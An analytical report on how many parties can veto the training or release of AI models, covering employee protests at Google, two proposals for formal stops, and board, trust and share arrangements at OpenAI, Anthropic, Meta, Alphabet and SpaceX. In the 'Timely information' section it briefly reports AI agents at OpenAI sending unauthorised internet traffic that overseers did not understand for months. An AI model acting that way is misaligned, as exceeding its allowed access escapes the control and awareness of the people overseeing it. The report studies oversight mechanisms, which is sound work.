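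Munger compares a veto to property, which its owner can exchange for favours. An outsider who wanted to paralyse the Sejm needed only one member willing to sell. Munger is not convinced that the veto ruined Poland. He remarks that a country can fall in many ways and that a weak government may not be the worst of them.

One country's collapse isn't enough evidence to settle that argument, but it does show that the harm a veto causes depends on which actions it prevents. If any of a hundred people at a company could block a change to a model, the company would rarely release anything rash, but it might also be unable to fix a security flaw while somebody was exploiting it.

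### From countries to companies

The most useful lesson from this research is to count veto players sceptically. Henisz's reduction for party control would also suit a company whose founder chooses both the board and its safety committee. Merkel's account of split bills suggests checking, for any company, whether managers can divide a release into smaller changes that don't need approval.

The statistics can't carry over to AI developers. Unusual veto players may cancel out across many countries and years, but among a handful of developers, one unusual investor or founder could change the result. There are also too few companies to estimate the effect of an extra veto while holding everything else constant. Henisz's scores don't solve this, because they assume that preferences are drawn at random, and the opinions of a company's directors aren't. Parties publish manifestos and legislators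 vote in public, but boards usually meet in private, so preferences are likely to be harder to learn for companies than for states.

A company is also easier to leave than a country. Slapin's *Veto Power* (2011), a book about the European Union, argues that a veto is a meaningful source of power only when leaving the organisation is extremely unlikely. Small member states have used their vetoes to override much larger neighbours. An AI developer's engineers can resign, and its founder can start another company. After a board refuses a training run, the same people may be preparing it elsewhere a year later, if they can raise the money and get the chips.

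## How to count vetoes in an AI developer

Three works have applied the idea of a veto directly to AI. None counts the veto players in any developer, but together they supply most of the parts of a counting procedure.

### Can employees be a veto player?

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Tsebelis's framework to military AI in the United States in an appendix. The status quo, as he saw it, was that few American AI organisations, and hardly any prominent ones, worked on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. The government and managers at several organisations wanted to change this. He argued that the change needed the agreement of three players (the government, the managers and the employees) and that a significant group of employees was refusing. He suspected that managers and officials had believed they were the only two players.

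His most prominent example of employees organising, described elsewhere in the paper, is the protest at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Google signed a contract to work on it in September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), and journalists revealed the contract the following March. About 4,000 employees then signed a letter of protest and a dozen resigned, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), though Belfield puts the signatures at 3,000. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

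The employees had no veto by the strict definition, because nothing suggests that Google needed their consent to renew. They also had no way to decide as a body. Belfield's definition has collective players decide by majority, but a letter shows only what its signatories want. The contract would end in March 2019 unless somebody renewed it, so Google's managers could meet the demand by doing nothing. Work continued until then, and Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts, as The Intercept (2018) reported.

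The main part of Belfield's paper offers a better explanation, bargaining power. AI companies depend on highly skilled people who are hard to replace, and they can't keep operating with minimal staff. He cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But he expected the supply of skilled people to grow, and he could not tell whether demand would keep pace. He also quotes two Google employees who were campaigning against the company's next controversial project, a censored search engine for China. They called fighting one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

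Later events support those two employees. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). In April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive to refuse classified military work (Financial Express, *‘We call on you, Sundar’*, 2026). Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon the same day. Alex Turner, a researcher who fought the deal internally, has since left and written about it in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

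Two episodes aren't enough to show how much pressure employees can exert, and the second letter had far fewer signatures than the first. Still, one protest ended a contract, while a similar protest failed to prevent another contract. Anyone who counted the employees as veto players in 2018 would have had to drop them by 2026, although there is no sign that anyone had changed the rules on whose consent Google needed. It seems better to leave them out in both years and accept that employees can sometimes get what they want without having a veto.

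### What a model with a built-in veto can prove

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes formal vetoes for committees that include researchers and people from the communities most exposed to military AI. These committees could halt the transfer or deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk that someone will use it for weapons, surveillance or violations of international law. The proposals are mostly for universities, research funders, conferences and online repositories, so only some carry over to frontier AI companies.

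One part of the three-part toy model in the paper's appendix describes how responsibility gets lost as more people share it. If n actors handle a piece of research and each coordinates with the others with probability α, the enforceable share of responsibility in the model is α^(n−1)/n. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this is about 13%. If there is a veto, the model sets the share at 100%.

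Another part is about competition. Each institution chooses a level of restraint, r, between 0 and 1, so as to maximise

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

where r̄ is its competitors' average restraint. The first term is the advantage from military funding, which is larger when competitors hold back. The second is the prestige of behaving ethically, and the third is the cost of restraint. If all institutions choose alike, their restraint works out at γ/(2κ + β). The default values are β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6, so r is 0.15. If there is a veto, the model skips this calculation and sets restraint at whatever level the modeller has chosen for the veto to enforce.

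The last part combines the results into a level of harm, which starts at 100 and falls by a percentage equal to the product of three numbers: how thoroughly institutions document risks, the enforceable share of responsibility, and restraint. With complete documentation, harm is about 98 without a veto and 20 with a veto that enforces restraint of 0.8. But if the modeller sets the enforced restraint at 0, harm is 100, slightly worse than with no veto.

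So the model's answer depends on a number the modeller chooses. It can illustrate what Sahoo and colleagues believe, but it can't be evidence that vetoes reduce harm, because they built it on the assumption that vetoes work. Veto holders in the model are never mistaken, uninformed, bought off or dismissed. They also never keep quiet, although König and Junge found that European governments with vetoes nearly always did.

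The paper's historical examples are stronger evidence. American universities must have a review board approve medical research on people before it starts, and they can lose federal funding if they don't maintain one. Sahoo and colleagues say studies as abusive as the Tuskegee syphilis study are now rare because of these boards, though they don't try to separate the boards' effect from that of other changes in medicine. They also concede that institutions can capture their own boards.

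Their sample rules include a charter under which a university committee of eight needs five votes to refuse a project. Their procedure for military grants gives the committee 30 days to decide, and if it reaches no decision, the university may accept the money. A committee working under both rules would let a grant through if it split four to four or couldn't meet in time. Because the grant doesn't need the committee's agreement, the committee isn't a veto player in Tsebelis's sense unless five members are ready to act in time.

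### Evidence that a stop works

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks every AI developer to say publicly who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who outside it can do anything if they disagree. It also asks what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them. A proper answer must name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop can satisfy the last requirement by saying so.

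The paper came out in October 2026, after the heads of several leading developers had said that the industry was moving too fast. As far as its authors could see, no developer had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them some interest in companies keeping more records. The paper lists fifty precedents, from football referees to the Roman tribunes, but only as illustrations, not as proof that the same arrangements would work for AI.

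The demand for a named person arises because responsibility tends to disappear inside committees. Veto player theory, however, treats a whole committee as one player. A count can accommodate both by listing the committee as the veto player and recording who would have to sign or announce its refusal.

They most want to know how many decisions changed after a challenge. They think this number is more informative than the number of stops, since frequent stops may mean either that the supervisor is alert or that earlier checks are weak. It also helps with a problem in the European record, where a veto holder that never used its veto might have got its way before the vote.

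The hardest veto to count is one that nobody has ever used. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Dropping every unused veto from the count would be too strict, because a new committee may not yet have seen a release worth refusing. A better rule is to count the veto but label it untested until its holder has used it or the company has run a drill in which somebody gives the order and the system stops.

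### A counting procedure

The procedure below is this report's own. It combines these ideas with the definitions that political scientists use for states.

1. Fix the decision. Name the model, what somebody wants to do with it, and whether the count is for starting or for stopping.
2. List everyone whose consent the company's charter, contracts and policies and the law require for that decision. For each, ask whether the decision could go ahead after a refusal, and what happens if there is no reply. The length of this list is the formal count.
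3. Test whether each veto is binding, whether its holder learns enough in time, whether the holder is independent, and whether others can get around the veto. One that passes all four tests is a real veto. One that fails any of them is nominal.
4. Remove the vetoes that are not binding, come too late or are easy to bypass. Where the failure is a lack of independence, merge the body with whoever controls it, because the two still amount to one check. The number left is the effective count.
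5. For each body on the original list, find the override coalition, which is the smallest group of people who can lawfully remove or overrule it.

The choice of decision in step 1 can change the answer completely. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may follow hundreds of smaller decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to classify as minor. A committee with a solid veto over releases may have no say in any of these.

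**Binding force.** Google's classified contract of April 2026 shows how a check can look firmer than it is. The parties agreed that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*. But the contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government decisions about operations. A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* argued that the "should not" wording has no legal weight, so using the AI in these ways wouldn't be a breach of contract. If these terms are right, Google is not a veto player over how the Pentagon lawfully uses the model. (They come from a single unnamed source who spoke to another outlet, The Information.)

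A veto is also weak if the people it restrains can remove it. When company policy requires a safety committee's consent, the strength of the committee's veto depends on who can amend the policy. If the chief executive can amend it alone, the veto lasts only as long as the chief executive accepts it. Google could drop its pledge on weapons in 2025 because it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

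**Timely information.** People can refuse only what they know about. The Google employees who wrote in April 2026 argued that classified uses might happen without their knowledge. Information can also arrive too late, even when nothing is secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations panel's report, recount that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 from AI agents the company was training and testing, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, anyone at OpenAI with the power to halt the agents would have lacked a clear reason to do so.

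For each body on the list, it therefore helps to record the date it receives the evidence and the last day a refusal would still make a difference. A committee that gets a 200-page safety report the evening before a launch has a formal veto but little time to decide whether to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar record for whole models, in which developers would publish how long each took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They warn that a long check is not necessarily a good one.

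The test of **independence** is who appoints, pays and can dismiss the veto holder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA's practice of having a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could endanger astronauts. They propose that all participating developers pay into a common fund for outside supervisors, so that no company pays its own supervisors directly. Sahoo and colleagues are less strict about money. They would have an institution pay for the independent lawyers who advise community members of its veto committee, but they also want legal protection against retaliation.

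Of the three powers, dismissal matters most because its holder can use it after a refusal. A founder who appoints a trustee for a fixed six-year term may find that she opposes him. If he can also dismiss her, he can replace her as soon as she does. Control over pay matters more than appointment but less than dismissal. Cutting a committee's budget doesn't cancel its veto, but it may leave the committee unable to examine what it is asked to approve.

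**Resistance to bypass.** Someone who meets a veto will look for another way to get the same result. He might split a release into updates too small to need approval, as German governments split bills, or give the work to a subsidiary that the rules don't cover. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a developer stopped by an outside supervisor could withdraw from the agreement, restructure, or move the work to another country.

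Project Maven shows that the result of this test depends on the decision chosen in step 1. The protest ended Google's part in the programme, but the programme survived, and The Decoder reports that Palantir, an American software company, now sells it. Even if Google's employees had held a formal veto over the company's contracts, they could have blocked only Google's participation, because the Pentagon could still have bought the technology from someone else.

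Outsiders will often lack the documents they need for these tests. If nobody outside a company knows whether the board can dismiss the safety committee, the count should be a range, such as "two or three", with a note stating which missing fact would settle it.

### Five bodies that count as one

In this invented example, a company wants to release a new model to the public. Its organisation chart shows five bodies with a role in the decision: the chief executive, a board of nine directors, a foundation with eight trustees, a safety committee of three of the directors, and a safety team.

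The safety team tests the model and writes a report. The other four must read it, but they can release the model against the team's advice. All four must consent to a release, so the formal count is four veto players.

Seven of the eight trustees are also directors, and they keep their seats at the foundation only while they remain on the board. Either body can approve a decision with five votes, so any five of these seven people can approve the release twice, once as directors and once as trustees. The board and the foundation therefore count as one veto player, which leaves three.

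The company's bylaws let a majority of the board dismiss the members of the safety committee at any time. If the committee refuses a release that the board wants, five directors can appoint a new committee and ask again. That leaves two veto players, the chief executive and the board.

The chief executive also holds shares with most of the votes, so he can elect and remove directors as he likes. Through the board, he can replace both the foundation's majority and the committee, which leaves him as the only veto player.

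| What the documents show | Veto players left | Who can overcome the committee's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team only advises | 4 (formal count) | Nobody found yet |
| Seven people sit on both the board and the foundation | 3 | Nobody found yet |
| The board can dismiss the committee | 2 | Five directors |
| The chief executive can elect and remove directors | 1 (effective count) | The chief executive alone |

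The last column gives the committee's override coalition. It shrinks from five people to one because of a fact about shares that isn't in the committee's charter.

In this example, adding a sixth body would not raise the count if the board could dismiss its members. The foundation would become a second veto player if a court or a university chose a majority of its trustees and neither the board nor the chief executive could remove them, even though the chief executive would still control everything else.

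Two bodies count as one veto player if one can dismiss the other, so a committee that the board can dismiss is counted as part of the board, however much the two disagree. A committee that nobody in the company can dismiss is counted separately, even while its veto is absorbed.

Merging a safety committee with the chief executive who can replace it may understate the committee's influence. Replacing it takes time, the dismissed members may tell the newspapers why they refused, and some engineers may leave. A chief executive who could win such a fight may still prefer to avoid it, so even a committee with no independence can restrain him a little. Henisz dealt with a similar problem by gradually reducing a country's score as one party tightened its hold on the legislature. One could likewise count the committee as, say, a third of a veto player, but nobody has the data to say whether a third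 is right. An effective count of one means that no one else in the company can hold out against a determined chief executive, although he may still hesitate to act.

### Other ways to measure the same company

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed a measure of voting power in the 1960s. It counts how often each voter could change the result by switching sides, across every possible combination of yes and no votes. A voter's power is their share of all these switches.

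A shareholder's voting power can differ greatly from their share of the votes. Suppose three shareholders hold 48%, 46% and 6% of a company's votes, and decisions need more than half. Any two of them can win together and nobody can win alone, so each has a third of the voting power, even the one with 6%. A count of veto players would not show this, because it treats the shareholders' meeting as a single player.

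The table compares Banzhaf's index with the effective count in four invented companies. It also gives the size of the smallest coalition that can approve a release.

| Who must approve a release | Effective count | Fewest people who can approve it | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder alone | 1 | 1 | Founder 100% |
| An independent board of nine, by majority | 1 | 5 | Each director 11% |
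| A chief executive and an independent committee of three, which decides by majority | 2 | 3 | Chief executive 40%, each member 20% |
| Three independent officials, who must all agree | 3 | 3 | Each official 33% |

In the third company, the chief executive's vote can change the result when at least two of the three committee members are in favour, which happens in four of the eight combinations of their votes. A committee member's vote can change the result only when the chief executive is in favour and the other two members disagree, which happens in two of the eight combinations of those three people's votes. The chief executive therefore has four of the ten chances to change the result, or 40%, and each committee member has two, or 20%.

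Banzhaf's index is useful for showing how power is divided inside a body, especially when some members have more votes than others. It is less useful for comparing bodies that must all agree, because it gives each of them an equal share, as in the last row. It also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, even though a chief executive and the directors he has chosen will probably vote the same way. Finally, it takes the list of voters as given, so if the founder of the second company could dismiss all nine directors, the index would still give each director 11% unless somebody had first noticed that they depended on the founder.

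A more serious weakness is that the count ignores the size of the smallest coalition. The first two companies both have one veto player, but a single person can order a release at the first, while at least five people must agree at the second. Anyone who wanted to misuse the second company's model would have to persuade, deceive or bribe five directors, any of whom might tell the other four. Anyone reporting a count of one should therefore always say whether the veto player is a person or a board and, if it is a board, how many votes it needs.

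Coalition size doesn't measure whether one person can block a release. The third and fourth companies both need three people to approve a release. Any official at the fourth can stop it by refusing, but at the third, the other two committee members can outvote a colleague who refuses. For someone worried about a reckless launch, this difference may matter more than the number of approvals required.

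All these figures describe who can lawfully approve a release. If one engineer can copy and publish the weights, the smallest group physically able to release the model is one person, whatever the charter requires.

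## Company documents on boards, trusts and founders' votes

A body that can only choose a company's directors has no veto over the release of a particular model, though news reports often treat the two powers as the same. To stop a release, it would have to replace enough directors before the launch, and the new directors would then have to vote against the model.

The counts of veto players below are this report's own, and they apply to the public release of a new model unless another decision is named. They cover only boards, trusts and shareholders, so the totals may be higher if laws, suppliers and safety policies are included.

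### OpenAI's Foundation and its committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later took investors' money through a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in this case means all of humanity. She and California's attorney general pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business.

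The most exact statement of the Foundation's powers is a memorandum that OpenAI signed in October 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025). The Foundation holds a special class of shares in the company, called Class N. As long as it keeps these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. Only that board can decide to give up the shares.

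The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change its stated mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Foundation's shares for harm

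These are vetoes in the strict sense, and they make the Foundation's control hard to dilute. But the company could train, alter or release a model without triggering any of them.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, holds the power over models. The memorandum contains two versions of this power. In one paragraph, the Foundation and the company agree to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions related to safety and security. In another, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit release.

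The two versions differ in what happens when the committee doesn't act. If the company needs the committee's approval, the release waits while the committee is evenly split or still reading the test results. If the committee can only halt a release, the release goes ahead until a majority of members agree to stop it. The university committee in Sahoo and colleagues' proposal had the same weakness. The Delaware Department of Justice lists only the power to halt. The contract between the Foundation and the company should settle which version applies. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the contract.

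Someone must also decide which actions "relate to" safety and security. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which on a broad reading includes training runs, retraining and use inside the company. Release is the only action the memorandum names explicitly, so it is unclear whether the committee could also withdraw a model already in public use. If so, it could order a stop on its own, which would make withdrawal easier than launch. Otherwise, its power over a model would end at launch, just as evidence from real use began to arrive.

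Company directors have a special duty to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original restructuring, called this a "critical foundational requirement". Like a public benefit corporation's general duty, it does not add anyone whose agreement is needed for a release. It is also hard to enforce, because a director who favours a release for financial reasons can usually cite a reason connected with the mission.

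#### How the committee does on the four tests

The committee's veto is more binding than an ordinary company policy, which a chief executive might be able to rewrite. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute about it.

The arrangements for **timely information** are fairly good. The committee's chair, who was Zico Kolter at the time of the restructuring, can attend all meetings of the company's board and committees. The chair also receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and anything else it sends them on safety and security. But the chair depends on what management chooses to tell the board, and the memorandum does not set a number of days between the arrival of the test results and the launch.

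Bypassing the committee through a subsidiary looks difficult, because the committee's remit covers every affiliate that the Foundation controls. It would be easier to keep a change from reaching the committee by describing it as product design.

The committee's weak point is its independence. Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but the memorandum lets the other members serve on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The Foundation's board gave the committee its authority by resolution in September 2024. OpenAI has promised that this authority will continue and must warn the attorney general before any material change to it, so abolishing the committee could lead to a lawsuit. Replacing its members would be simpler, because a board can ordinarily choose who sits on its committees and the memorandum does not take that power away.

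#### One veto player or three?

The Foundation has appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a May 2026 summary of research by Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there. The two boards are unlikely to disagree because they share so many members.

OpenAI agreed to reduce this overlap slightly. Within a year of the restructuring, by about the end of October 2026, at least one Foundation director besides the committee's chair was to be off the company's board. A second outsider can ask difficult questions and vote no, but two people are not a majority. Even completely separate boards would leave the number of veto players unchanged, because the Foundation could still dismiss the company's directors. For the same reason, the committee and the Foundation's board count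 as one veto player.

Under these documents, a release has two formal veto players, the company and the committee, if the committee really has an approval right. The only effective veto player is the Foundation's board, a majority of which can also override the committee.

Although the count here is one, the veto player is the Foundation's board, so several people have to agree. No shareholder can dismiss the directors, whom Fried and Reiter regard as fully insulated from investors, and the chief executive can't lawfully replace them. It is less clear whether they could resist him in practice, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back after most of the staff threatened to leave.

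Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen thinks the Foundation's control is "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal may be a counterexample, although it failed. Weissman's point is about whether the nonprofit has used its power, so it would be fairer to call the committee's veto "untested" than "illusory", as long as nobody outside has seen it stop a release.

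The attorneys general are not veto players over decisions about models. The California Attorney General must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, such as a change of control of the company or the loss of its power to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but the change doesn't need the attorney general's agreement. No clause requires notice of a training run or a release.

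### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) also reported the listing, which raised a record $81.3 billion. The arrangements in the prospectus are therefore no longer only planned.

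Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, describes the company's main innovation as adding a trust to that legal form. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's first public account of the trust, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes five trustees whose power to fill board seats would grow until they chose a majority of the board.

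There are now five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out on its opening pages:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
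| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

(OpenAI's Class N shares carry control of the company, while Anthropic's carry almost no votes. The shared letter is a coincidence.)

The Class F share is unusual because its voting weight is fixed. A founder with ten-vote shares loses influence by selling them, or when the company issues many new shares to other people. Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1% of the general votes in either case. They hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to the table in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That total includes some options and some shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes for others. The Tech Portal valued all outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 13 billion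 shares. The founders therefore have roughly an eighth of the shares but more than half of the general votes.

Each founder still with the company has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and a majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore determine the result of a general shareholder vote, as Protos pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If two founders left, three of the remaining five would be enough. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities. These votes don't affect a decision that the Class F share already settles.

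#### Who has a majority of the board?

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself and shareholders elect another three, whom the founders can choose with their 50.1%. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The usual description of the board, that the trust elects four of the seven directors, leaves out this consent requirement.

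HeadTopics is a news aggregator, which is a weak source for a detail this important, but other evidence fits. According to the prospectus, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for an exception. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi, also noted that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The exemption allows a founder to sit on the committee that can limit the trust's power.

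If the account is right, the trust and the founders have three votes each, and the seventh director is someone both sides could accept at the time of appointment, so neither side can be sure of a majority. The trust and the founders' committee are two veto players in the choice of that director. If they can't agree on a replacement, the current director may stay or the seat may remain empty.

An empty seat has previously left the trust without a majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board as it stood in early October, before the listing. The trust had the right to elect four directors but had filled only three of the seats. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the board split three against three, the chief executive could break the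 tie. The trustees apparently could have filled the fourth seat, which would have given the trust's directors a majority.

#### Could the trust stop a model?

Nothing in the published account of the Class T share requires Anthropic to get the trustees' consent before releasing a model, even one they consider dangerous. The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, because they exercise their authority through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

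They could ask their three directors to call for a vote, and could replace any who refused. A resolution to stop the release needs four votes out of seven. If the three directors the founders can choose oppose it, the seventh director decides. If that director abstains, the vote is tied. Unless somebody has a casting vote, the resolution then fails and the release goes ahead as management had planned.

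The same arithmetic would favour the trust's directors if management needed the board's permission to launch, because the founders' side would then need a fourth vote. So the trust's influence over a model depends heavily on whether the board must approve a release or merely has the right to stop one. The share classes don't determine which rule applies, but an internal policy could.

The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because loops listed both as directors chosen by the trust, the trustees can probably remove them from the board. KSL doesn't mention any power for the committee to refuse a release. Unless its charter grants that power, the committee is advisory and doesn't add to the count of veto players.

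The trust might also agree with management about most models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, even a veto for the trust would often be absorbed, at least with the present trustees.

Based on these documents, the board, which needs four votes, is the only veto player for a release at Anthropic by both the formal and the effective count. The trust and the founders are independent of each other in some respects, but neither has a separate veto over a model.

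#### Who can overrule the trust?

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to loops. Short terms make a trustee vulnerable to colleagues, who can decline to re-elect one they disagree with, but give founders and shareholders no say in the choice.

People outside the trust can also overrule it, but three accounts differ on how. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of shareholders end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. In early October, loops found no such power in the company's charter, which allowed the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one only if the trust consented. The writer concluded that the switch must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Later that month, Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule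 the trust.

These accounts are compatible if the power to end or override the trust has passed to different shareholders. The new Class E shares give employees a vote on certain limited matters, which could include ending or overriding the trust, though this is an inference. Knowing the exact threshold and which classes of shares count towards it would show which shareholders could together override the trust.

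Fried and Reiter approve of the switch because it protects investors from trustees who might wreck the company. Investors who hold the switch are an outside check on the trust, though their interest is mainly financial. If founders and employees hold it instead, the trust is closer to a safety committee that the chief executive can dismiss, because they are the people whose work the trust is supposed to oversee.

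Anthropic's founders would need employees' votes to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reports that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, so a new engineer with little stock would have hardly any say. If he has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic's employees, who numbered about 5,300 in September 2026, are a collective veto player over that decision. Google's employees had no such veto when they protested over military contracts. The veto would apply only to overruling the trust, so Anthropic's employees couldn't use it to block a model release.

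Employees are also not fully independent of the founders, who run the company that pays them. Some may think an obstructive trust lowers the value of their shares, including those they have promised to give away. But persuading thousands of people takes time and would be hard to do quietly, which gives the trust some protection against a founder who wants to remove it quickly.

The founders' Class F share disappears once most of them have left, according to KSL, and the board then divides into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. With seven directors, each annual election would fill only two or three seats, so an outsider would need at least two of these elections to win a majority that way. The employees' Class E shares expire with the founders' share. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but doubts this will happen before the most important decisions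 about AI are made. The trust may therefore be weakest when a check on the founders would be most useful.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, compares Anthropic's share classes with those of Meta, Musk's companies and the New York Times. The New York Times is the closest match for Anthropic's trust, since one family holds most of a class of shares that elects a majority of the directors. Meta is the closest match for the founders' share, with one large difference.

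Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and board chair, holds a majority of the company's voting power, which Renta put at above 60%. The directors could vote against a release he wanted, but he could ordinarily replace them. The board therefore doesn't count as a separate veto player, and the effective count is one, with an override coalition of one.

Other shareholders can put proposals to a vote at Meta's annual meeting, but the proposals can't pass if Mark Zuckerberg opposes them. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety through such proposals, and Meta resisted. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The payment resulted from public claims rather than shareholder votes. It was a penalty for past conduct and gave nobody the right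 to block Meta's next product.

Alphabet owns Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, and for years Alphabet's annual proxy statements have reported their combined voting power as slightly above half. Neither has a majority alone, but together they can choose the board, which appoints the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The other shareholders' votes decide the outcome when the two founders disagree.

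Alphabet has an effective count of one when its two founders vote together, because the pair acts as a single veto player. Pichai is in a weaker position than Zuckerberg because other people can dismiss him. This limits what he can do with a model against the founders' wishes, but it doesn't limit the founders. Alphabet's share structure lets them replace the people who approve models, but it gives them no separate right to approve a model and doesn't mean anyone consults them before a launch.

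Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. In the same report, Reuters contrasted Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people with SpaceX's stock listing in June 2026, which "concentrated power with Musk". If Musk has a majority of the votes and can use it to remove directors, SpaceX is in the same position as Meta. A special share class or a committee whose members he couldn't dismiss would change that. The count for SpaceX is therefore probably one, but confirming it would require knowing the terms for removing its directors.

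### One order in five companies

The table gives this report's counts of veto players for a public release. "Company" in the second column means whoever has authority to decide for the company, normally the board, or the chief executive if the board has delegated the decision.

| Developer | Formal count | Effective count | Votes needed to decide | Who can replace the veto player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
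| OpenAI | 2 (company, safety committee) | 1 (Foundation's board) | A majority of the Foundation's board | No shareholder |
| Anthropic | 1 (company) | 1 (company's board) | 4 of 7 directors | Trust and founders, each in part |
| Meta | 1 (company) | 1 (Zuckerberg) | 1 person | Nobody |
| Alphabet | 1 (company) | 1 (Page and Brin) | 2 people, if they agree | Nobody, if they agree |
| SpaceX | 1 (company) | Probably 1 (Musk) | Probably 1 person | Probably nobody |

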